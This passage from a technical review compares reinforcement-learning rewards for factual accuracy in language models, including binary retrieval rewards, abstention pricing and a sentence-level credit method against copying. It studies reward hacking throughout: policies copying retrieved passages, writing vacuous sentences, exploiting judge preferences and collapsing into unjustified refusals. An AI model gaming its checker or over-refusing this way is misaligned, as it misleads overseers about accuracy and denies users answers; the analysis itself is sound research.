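The length penalty offsets the recall reward, which encourages longer answers. It is zero up to 850 tokens and then grows steadily, reaching −1 at 2,048. Responses grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training, so they mostly stayed below the 850-token threshold.

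Li and colleagues varied the weights of the factual rewards. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Its recall measure is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of the original model.

| Factual rewards | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – | – |
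| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Training for truthfulness alone cut recall on LongWiki almost in half, even with the preference reward in place. Chen and colleagues' ablation showed no such loss of detail. The truthfulness reward has no smoothing, so a response with a single safe claim can score nearly the maximum. These results fit the idea that smoothing protects against collapse, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, and the same policy's recall didn't fall on LongFact.

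Results with FActScore as the reward are similarly mixed. In Li and colleagues' tables, GRPO with FActScore lowered recall on LongWiki from 0.661 to 0.532 but raised it slightly on LongFact and Factory, although they write that such training consistently sacrifices recall for precision. Loss of detail from a precision reward seems to be a real risk but not inevitable.

They also tested a much simpler way of adding detail, which was to reward FActScore plus the number of claims. All three policies below started from the same fine-tuned model.

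| Reward | LongWiki *F*₁ | LongFact *F*₁ | Factory *F*₁ | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.184 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.242 | 79.3% |

Most of the improvement came from having any reward for making more claims. The checklist added a little on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, although GPT-4.1 preferred KLCF's answers more often. KLCF's practical advantage may be speed, since a training step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 with FActScore. KLCF first needs about 20 hours of preparation, but other runs can reuse it.

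A checklist can also carry over the original model's gaps. If none of the eight sampled answers mentions an important fact, the policy gets no recall credit for including it. The truthfulness model can repeat the original model's misconceptions, although training it on claims checked against Wikipedia should correct some of them.

### How far to trust the judges

Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues used no human raters, so the case for the relevance reward rests on win rates from GPT-4o. They deliberately chose a different judge from the Llama model used in training, and the improvement carried over. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of one judge. The policy could still have learned preferences that both judges share, such as for neat headings or a confident tone.

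A high win rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, its non-reasoning counterpart. QwQ's precision was 13 points lower, at 38.3%, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers 68.0% of the time. Training with only such a judge as the reward could easily produce longer and less accurate answers.

For KLCF, GPT-4.1 was told to consider both factuality and comprehensiveness when comparing answers, but comprehensiveness seems to have mattered more. The checklist-only policy won 81.5% of its comparisons on Factory even though its precision, 0.27, was below the original model's. The truthfulness-only policy had a precision of 0.49 and won 15.3%. GPT-4.1 compared each pair of answers in both orders, which removes the effect of any preference for position but not of any preference for length.

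The factuality measures aren't independent of the rewards either. Chen and colleagues replaced the language models inside VeriScore for the final tests but kept its procedure, so both versions treat a claim as unsupported when a web search is inconclusive. A policy can raise its score on both by choosing facts that are easy to find online. The overlap is greater in KLCF, where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled the claims for the checklist and the truthfulness model and also judged the final answers. For several of the benchmarks, it used a local copy of Wikipedia for both tasks. If Qwen wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the policy can learn to write such claims, and the evaluation will count them as an improvement.

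## An all-or-nothing factuality reward

A composite reward gives partial credit, so an answer with a few false claims can still score well. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead tried a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no factual error anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise. Omissions don't count as errors, so "I don't know" also scores 1, and only the KL penalty discourages the policy from giving that answer to every question.

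### From question to reward

The training questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 picked out those whose answers contain checkable facts. The researchers searched Google with each question's reference answer and saved up to ten web pages, dropping questions with fewer than three. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
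2. For each answer, a keyword search over the saved pages returns the eight passages that best match it.
3. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the policy's own family, reads the question, the answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions. The reward is 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy from the eight rewards, with the usual KL penalty.

If two of the eight answers pass, each gets an advantage of +1.7 and the other six get −0.6. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

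The paper defines an answer as correct if evidence supports everything in it, but the verifier's instructions also allow claims that the passages don't mention. At the rates in Song and colleagues' sample (55% of claims supported, under 3% contradicted), an answer with 20 independent claims would have about a 54% chance of containing no contradiction, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of being fully supported. The lenient rule makes the reward usable for long answers, but it also accepts invented details that the saved pages don't cover.

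### The case against partial credit

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a graded score such as VeriScore is noisy because it depends on how a model splits the answer into claims, so a change of style can raise it. A graded score also rewards padding, whereas under the binary reward an answer that contains a contradiction fails, however many true statements it includes. Bad retrieval also does less harm under the binary reward, because every answer passes when the passages are off topic.

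They also trained with three alternative rewards. Accepting any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5 lowered general skills. Rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims led the policy to add true statements of little relevance. A factuality rating from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles. None of these rewards required every extracted claim to pass, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of all-or-nothing scoring from that of dropping claim extraction.

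The argument about noise is also open to doubt. If a checker wrongly objects to one claim in a correct answer with 20 claims, a graded score falls by 0.05 and a binary one falls from 1 to 0. If the checker made this mistake on 2% of claims, about a third of these answers would score 0 under the binary reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward equal to the share of supported claims with an all-or-nothing version. The graded version led to slightly more accurate individual claims, and the two differed little in the share of answers without errors.

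### Results on Qwen3

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reasoning models. The long-form column below gives the share of claims that the evidence didn't support, averaged over biographies and questions about real-world entities. The short-form column gives the share of wrong answers on PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame) and GPQA (graduate-level science), where the models could answer "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge responses to general instructions and adjusts for length. The last column averages the AlpacaEval score with nine other tests of general skills, including mathematics and coding.

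| Model and training | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
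| GRPO with binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

For the larger model, the binary reward leads by only three points on long answers. Its main advantages are on short questions, where it rewards the model for declining to answer, and on AlpacaEval.

The trained 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions when allowed to. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't reduced the model's ability to produce correct answers.

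The comparison with VeriScore is somewhat unfair in both directions. The researchers stopped training if any general skill fell by more than 10%, so the tests in the table also helped to select the models. They stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps instead of about 2,000, but its AlpacaEval score had already fallen by 23%. Their VeriScore reward also seems to have had no relevance term like the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. So the binary reward beat plain precision, but they didn't test it against a composite reward.

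### Does the KL penalty protect length?

The formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of a passing answer relative to a failing one by exp(1/β). At β = 0.001, that factor is *e*¹⁰⁰⁰, so the best policy is effectively the original model with its failing answers removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

This fits the selective refusals. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, refuses 1% of the time and is wrong the rest of the time. If the wrong answers are removed, 95% of the remaining responses are correct. If the model had been correct only 0.1% of the time, with the same refusal rate, 91% of the remaining responses would be refusals.

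The same rule favours short answers, though. If the original model writes five-claim and twenty-claim answers equally often, and each claim passes 90% of the time, then 83% of the passing answers have five claims. Raising β to 0.003 doesn't change this, because a factor of *e*³³³ still removes virtually all the failing answers.

β does matter in real training, which doesn't reach this optimum, because it sets the penalty for drifting onto a narrow set of safe answers. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, a tenth of a point of reward offsets the penalty for 100 nats of drift at β = 0.001 and 33 nats at 0.003. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the weight, 0.001 produced very short, uninformative answers and 0.003 prevented them. Yet they used 0.001 for the main 8B model, whose AlpacaEval score held up. They probably ran the comparison on the 4B model. If so, the safe weight depends on the model,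 as it seemed to for the T5 summarisers.

On biographies, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). So the penalty didn't cancel the pressure towards brevity, but almost all of the net reduction was in wrong claims. This was easier to achieve on biographies because about 70% of the original claims were wrong. The paper doesn't report these counts for subjects the model knows well, where shortening answers would remove more correct claims.

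Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with no KL penalty, using a reward of 1 for a long answer only if the reference material supported every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 for thin answers and another 0.2 for formatting errors. The penalty for thin answers is a weak incentive for detail. If each claim has a 98% chance of passing, a one-claim answer gets an average reward of 0.78 after the full thinness penalty, while a detailed answer with 20 claims gets 0.67. The detailed answer gets the higher average only when each claim has at least about a 99% chance of passing.

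Claim counts fell in every test. The number of correct claims per answer, calculated by multiplying the claim count by the reported accuracy, fell by 27% to 47% on LongFact, where the original models were already 85% to 90% accurate, and by 41% to 58% on FACTS Grounding, which asks about long documents supplied in the prompt. On biographies, the change ranged from a 43% loss to a 27% gain, partly because the policies declined 20% to 30% of the requests. The 2% loss in Chen, Asai and colleagues' biographies is better than most of these results, which suggests that the KL penalty helped, but it is within the range seen on biographies without the penalty.

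Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. One rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which made answers longer but less accurate.

The same group later tested an all-or-nothing reward on its own in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A response scores zero if even one sentence is unsupported. The group compared this reward with a combined one that weights full support at 0.5, a checklist of key points at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. The table shows the results on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges.

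| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Combined | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B, original | 37% | 62% | 18.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 76% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Combined | 77% | 70% | 13.7 |

For the Llama model, the combined reward gave as many fully supported answers as the all-or-nothing reward, with far better coverage, so accuracy didn't require losing that detail. Early all-or-nothing runs on this model shortened answers so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The all-or-nothing reward also cut Qwen's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues' lenient reward left general skills intact. The stricter checker may explain the difference, but the list of training settings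 doesn't include a KL weight, so a weaker KL penalty may also have contributed.

### Putting a price on declining

For short questions, a trainer can set the reward for declining separately. Suppose a correct answer earns *c*, declining earns *d* and a wrong answer earns *w*. A policy with a probability *p* of being right gains by answering if

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *d*, or *p* > (*d* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*)

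For short questions, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a bad format. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right exceeds 10%. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and KnowRL gives 2, 1 and −1 for the same outcomes. KnowRL is one of five factuality methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

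| Reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Under the binary retrieval-augmented reward, answering can score no higher than declining to answer. Without a KL penalty, training would give a policy no incentive to answer any question it might get wrong.

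Wei and colleagues varied the reward for declining to answer, which tests the arithmetic. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The thresholds and some of the shares below are calculated from their figures.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
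| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% increased refusals by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the answers it removed were correct. That is within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. But only 13% of the answers removed by going from 25% to 50% were correct, so the policy estimates its own accuracy only roughly. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but they measure truthfulness as correct answers minus wrong ones, which scores answers the same way as that reward. A user who minds errors less would want a lower threshold.

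GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers declines and earns 0.1 while the other three are wrong and earn 0, the refusal therefore gets an advantage of +1.7, the same as a correct answer among three wrong ones. Setting the reward for declining as low as 0.1 thus makes no difference when a group contains no correct answer, which happens in 27% of groups of eight attempts on a question that the policy gets right 15% of the time. *KARL* (2026) describes the result as an abstention trap, in which, early in training, groups of wrong answers and refusals dominate what the policy learns about declining, and accuracy stops improving or falls. Wei and colleagues' policy avoided the trap when it had documents to read, but without them its accuracy on CRAG fell from 40.1% to 38.7%.

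Wang and colleagues also found that models learn to decline much faster than they learn to answer correctly. MiMo's wrong answers on a trivia test dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy rose noticeably only afterwards. Models can also learn to decline too often. KnowRL collapsed into refusals when Amatya and colleagues used the released learning rate or skipped the supervised stage that normally comes first.

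The habit can also depend on the prompt. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues told the model in only half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

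## Copying in answers written from retrieved passages

Many question-answering systems retrieve documents and put the best passages into the model's prompt. The checker then compares the answer with those passages, so a model can nearly always pass the check by repeating them. Pham and colleagues tried the usual ways to limit copying, including a KL penalty and a direct penalty for copying, and then designed a reward that gives copied text no credit.

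The initial reward was a form of factual precision, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Like most precision rewards, it made answers shorter. The prompt told the models to write in their own words, so copying also broke an instruction, but the checker didn't test for copying.

### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five words or more with the passages, and as self-written otherwise. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, *s*_c the share of those that the checker accepts, and *s*_a the share of self-written sentences that it accepts. Then

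reward = *s*_a + ρ (*s*_c − *s*_a)

If copied sentences pass more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model can raise its reward by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable.

To measure the gap, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from each model before training. With Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of self-written sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. On ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations, it rejected 23.9% and 3.0%. Putting these rates into the formula gives the expected reward:

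| Share of sentences copied | Reward on ASQA | Reward on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 76.1% |
| Half | 90.3% | 86.6% |
| All | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Copying pays most on ELI5, where the model's own sentences are least reliable.

In RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words contain an error, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. A faulty checker therefore isn't the main cause of copying.

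Among self-written sentences, the checker also accepted more of those that resembled the passages: 75% of the third least similar to any passage sentence, 86% of the middle third and 91% of the closest third. A model can therefore score higher by moving closer to the source without copying enough to count under the five-word rule. Even before any training, picking the best-scoring of the eight answers raised the copy share for every model and question set.

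### Five training runs on one reward

The next table shows ASQA results for Qwen3.5-9B after training on this reward in five ways. The vacuous column gives the share of supported self-written sentences that the checker also accepts from the question alone. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that the responses contain.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Expected answers |
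|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

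Without a penalty, the share of the policy's answers that contained no sentences of its own rose from 15% to 81% by the end. If the policy had copied every sentence and support rates had stayed at their original levels, the reward would have reached only 95.8%, so it must also have been choosing sentences more likely to be supported, whether it copied or wrote them.

Llama-3.1-8B reached 99.8% on the same reward in a different way. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." The share of expected answers fell from 35.2% to 0.5%, a failure that checking only for copying would not have revealed.

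The KL penalty kept the share of copied text in Qwen's answers steady. However, the answers still became 18% shorter, more of the sentences Qwen wrote itself were vacuous, and refusals more than doubled.

Pham and colleagues ran only two KL weights, β = 0 and GRPO's default of β = 0.04. They dismiss other values because, under the formula for the best policy, a larger β shrinks the reward gain and the side effects together. That is true of the best policy, but it doesn't show that 0.04 is a good compromise. Tripling β was enough to prevent very short answers in Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments, so the weight can matter a great deal in practice. A somewhat stronger penalty might have kept part of Qwen's gain with far fewer refusals.

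The copy penalty subtracts λ times the answer's copy share from the reward. The researchers set λ to the gap *s*_c − *s*_a in the model's own answers to the training questions, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that copying would not raise the reward on average. Copying fell sharply, but nearly two-thirds of the answers became refusals, which contain almost no copied text and so account for part of the fall.

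Refusals earned a high reward. They made up 64.5% of answers and the average reward was 92.0%, so they must have scored at least about 88% on average, even if every other answer was perfect. Sentences the original model wrote itself passed only 84.7% of the time. Once the penalty had removed most of the advantage of copying, refusing was the safest option left. Each model's run used only one value of λ, so it is unknown whether a smaller penalty would have prevented this.

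For DPO, Pham and colleagues ranked the original model's answers by the reward and trained on the resulting pairs, which raised the copy share by 15 percentage points. When they kept only pairs whose copy shares differed by at most two points and whose sentence counts differed by at most one, the copy share still rose by six points. Matched answers can differ in how closely they paraphrase the passages, so the preferred ones may still have taught the model to stay close to the passages.

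Even so, the matched version had the mildest side effects of the five versions. Refusals and vacuous sentences stayed at their original levels, and the score for including the expected answers fell by less than two points. Its reward also rose the least, by 3.3 points.

### Credit for self-written sentences

The researchers' own method, authored-sentence credit, replaces the reward for an answer with a credit for each sentence. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

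- Copying: less than half of its words lie in verbatim matches with the passages.
- Vacuity: the checker doesn't accept it when given the question in place of the passages.
- Support: the checker accepts it when given the passages.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero. For one that passes all three, the credit depends on *p*, the checker's probability that the passages support it. With the threshold for support at 0.5, the formula is

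credit = 1 + log₂ *p*

This gives 0 at the threshold, 0.26 at *p* = 0.6, 0.85 at *p* = 0.9 and 1 at *p* = 1. A sentence that barely passes the checker therefore scores much lower than one with *p* close to 1.

The method also changes what GRPO compares. Instead of whole answers, it compares all the sentences in all the answers to a question. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their credits, a sentence's advantage is

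(credit − μ) ÷ σ

and only that sentence's tokens receive it.

One test question is about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax winnings from other jurisdictions. Suppose a model gives this answer: "California does not tax California Lottery winnings. People can win lotteries in California. Prizes from lotteries elsewhere are taxable, though." The first sentence is copied word for word, and the second adds nothing to the question. The third is in the model's own words. Suppose the checker gives that third sentence a probability of 0.9.

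Suppose the only other answer in the group has two self-written sentences with the same probability of 0.9 and one invented tax rate. The first answer then has a precision of 1 and the second 0.67.

| Sentence | Credit | Advantage in ordinary GRPO | Advantage with sentence credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, copied | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| First answer, vacuous | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| First answer, self-written and supported | 0.85 | +1 | +1 |
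| Second answer, self-written and supported | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
| Second answer, self-written and supported | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
| Second answer, invented rate | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences because they appear in an answer with no false sentences, and it discourages two good sentences because they appear in an answer with an invented one. With sentence-level credit, the other sentences in an answer affect a sentence's credit only through the group's average.

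A sentence that fails a test gets zero credit, the lowest possible, so it always ranks last in its group. Normalisation preserves this ranking because it subtracts the same μ from every sentence's credit and divides by the same σ. The failed sentence's advantage is therefore −μ/σ, which is negative whenever any sentence in the group has earned credit. If none has, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

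The method also removes one incentive to shorten answers. If the reward were precision, deleting the invented rate would raise the second answer's reward to 1 and raise the advantage of its other two sentences. With sentence credit, the deletion would lower their advantage from 1.0 to 0.8, because the group's average credit would rise. The method doesn't directly reward longer answers either, because the token that ends an answer always has an advantage of zero.

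Pham and colleagues calculated the advantages that ordinary GRPO would assign to the answers they had sampled before training. Among sentences with non-zero advantage, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of copied sentences, 58.8% of vacuous ones and 75.5% of those that pass all three tests. They attribute this to the answer-level comparison, but the reward contributes at least as much, because precision gives copied and self-written sentences the same credit.

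A fairer test uses the same credit for both versions and changes only the level of comparison. Among non-vacuous sentences that the model wrote itself, the correlation with a different checker's verdicts was 0.07 for the answer-level advantage and 0.21 for the sentence-level advantage. The sentence-level advantage is better, though still weakly related to whether a sentence is supported.

*FARCA* (2026) assigns credit within sentences. GPT-4o extracts the atomic facts from each sentence and marks the words that express each one, and only the tokens in those words receive that fact's reward. Sentence-level credit scores each sentence as a whole, so this finer credit could help with sentences that mix supported and unsupported facts, such as those Min and colleagues found in biographies written by ChatGPT.

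### Four models and five question sets

Pham and colleagues trained four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Llama, and tested each on five sets of questions, giving 20 settings. Three of the sets were not used in training. All policies had a KL weight of 0.04. The comparison included the KL and copy penalties and a plain sentence reward, which scores each sentence by its support without accounting for copying or vacuity.

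The main measure is the error rate of self-written sentences, meaning the share that the passages don't support. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judges whether a sentence is supported. The next table gives averages over the five question sets for the largest model of each family.

| Model and training | Errors | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals |
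|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 13.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 50 | 24.2% | 4.7% |
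| KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 49 | 25.5% | 4.0% |
| Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 40 | 29.6% | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 50 | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 55 | 13.7% | 0.7% |

Authored-sentence credit lowered the error rate in all 20 settings, by a median of 38%, compared with 31% to 36% for the other methods. It was also the only method that made answers longer on average for all four models, by 6% to 12%. The number of unsupported self-written sentences per answer fell in 16 settings, so the error rate did not fall only because answers had more sentences.

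The older methods did better with Llama than with Qwen on ASQA. The KL penalty cut Llama's error rate by nearly a third, and its main side effect was a three-point rise in copying. The copy penalty cut copying by more than half and raised refusals by only about two points, but it also made answers 21% shorter.

The paper defines a shortcut as a rise of more than three points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a fall in answer length to below 85% of the original. The three older methods took shortcuts in 55 of their 60 results. That count falls to 43 with a margin of five points and 29 with a margin of ten. Authored-sentence credit took no shortcuts at any of the three margins. It had the lowest error rate among methods without a shortcut in 18 of the 20 settings at the three-point margin, but in only eight at the ten-point margin.

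The paper's other main result is a median rise of 46% in supported self-written sentences. This measure ignores copied sentences, so a policy can raise it by rewording a sentence it would otherwise have copied, without adding any information. Pham and colleagues also measured how many key points of a reference answer each response covered, whether or not the wording was copied. Average coverage rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%.

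In one of the paper's examples, a small change in wording can decide whether a sentence gets credit. Answering a question about Linux, the original Qwen model wrote that the system is "very much like UNIX and has become increasingly popular", and the trained model wrote "very similar to UNIX and has gained significant popularity". Both sentences open and close with the same phrases from the source. By the five-word rule, 11 of the 21 words in the first sentence are copied and 10 of the 21 in the second, so the first gets no credit and the second can get full credit.

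The policies don't seem to have systematically exploited the copying threshold. The share of self-written sentences just below it fell from 11.3% to 9.2%, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 settings. But the test only matches strings of words, and policies might still learn to exploit the threshold with longer or harder training.

### Which parts of the method matter

For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. The error rates below are averages calculated from their results on the five question sets.

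| Version | Errors | Supported self-written sentences | Copy share | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copying test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| Answers compared instead of sentences | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Same credit for every accepted sentence | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

Without the copying test, copying rose above the original model's 28.1%. Errors among self-written sentences fell slightly, probably because the policy could copy when it had low confidence in its own wording. Dropping the vacuity test brought back some vacuous sentences. It also doubled the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, but slightly lowered it on two other sets.

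The version that compares whole answers is the most useful for a trainer who doesn't want to modify GRPO. It adds up the credits in each answer and uses the total as an ordinary reward. Changing what earns credit was enough to keep copying and vacuous sentences below their original levels. The policy wrote more, as with other rewards that count supported statements, and its error rate was higher than the full method's.

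Small differences in this table are weak evidence, because two runs of the full method had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA, and most of the variants had only one run. The same is true of the preprint's main comparison, where each older method had one run per model and authored-sentence credit had two on the larger Qwen model and three on the smaller one. However, every authored-sentence credit run beat the original model on all five question sets.

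### What judges and people preferred

Two language models, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, compared whole answers with the original model's. They were instructed not to count quotation for or against an answer.

| Training | Reward | Win rate with Gemma | Win rate with Mistral | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | – | – | 45.0% |
| KL penalty | 92.7% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
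| Copy penalty | 90.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 90.6% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 46.8% |

Authored-sentence credit produced the second-smallest increase in reward, and its answers were about as good overall as the original model's. The plain sentence reward did almost as well. After a statistical adjustment for length, Gemma chose authored-sentence credit in 48.9% of comparisons with the original model, 50.1% with the KL-trained model and 49.2% with the sentence reward. Pham and colleagues argue that the adjustment is too harsh because the extra words carry supported content. Either way, the judges found the method's answers more reliable but similar in quality.

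The error rates also come from Gemma. A sentence counts as an error only if Gemma assigns "Yes, supported" a probability below about one in three billion. The researchers chose this cut-off to match human labels on half of the RAGTruth answers. On the other half, Gemma's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) was 81%.

Two graduate-level annotators, who didn't know which model had written what, judged one self-written sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B for 250 ELI5 questions. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a 25% reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). With Gemma as the automatic judge, the unsupported share for the same model and question set fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%, so automatic judging may exaggerate the gain.

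The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 pairs, the original model's in 12 and neither in 41. If there were no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur about one time in eight. When they compared the new method's answers with the KL-trained policy's, they preferred the new method's in 28 pairs and the older method's in 14.

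### Refusals that were right

Pham and colleagues treat any substantial rise in refusals as a shortcut, but the models were instructed to say when the passages didn't contain the answer. Gemma classified the passages as containing the full answer for only about a quarter of the ELI5 questions, and part of the answer for some of the others. The original Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer 4% of ELI5 questions, and the KL-trained version declined 46%.

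Across the models, 79% of the KL-trained policies' refusals were on questions that the passages didn't answer. Much of what the paper counts against the KL penalty may therefore be an improvement, but not all of it can be, since both judges still preferred the original models' answers overall. The copy penalty failed more clearly, because 47% of the refusals from policies trained with it were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

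Authored-sentence credit errs in the other direction, by discouraging refusals. A refusal is usually either vacuous or unsupported, so it earns nothing and ranks below any answer in its group that earns credit. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. About 5.5% of the models' own sentences in these answers were errors, but an accurate answer can still fail to address the question. On 181 such questions, the new answers won only 32.3% of comparisons with the original refusals.

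Pham and colleagues suggest adding an objective for justified refusals. One option is a separate reward for declining to answer, which others use on short questions. Here, though, the right reward depends on what the passages contain, so the trainer would have to label each question as answerable or not.

### Copying as a remedy

The low error rate of copied sentences can also be a reason to encourage copying. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy more so that they would rely on the supplied text instead of what they had learned in training. They were particularly concerned with medicine, where a reader may not be able to tell whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning of the source. A quotation gives the reader the source's exact words as evidence.

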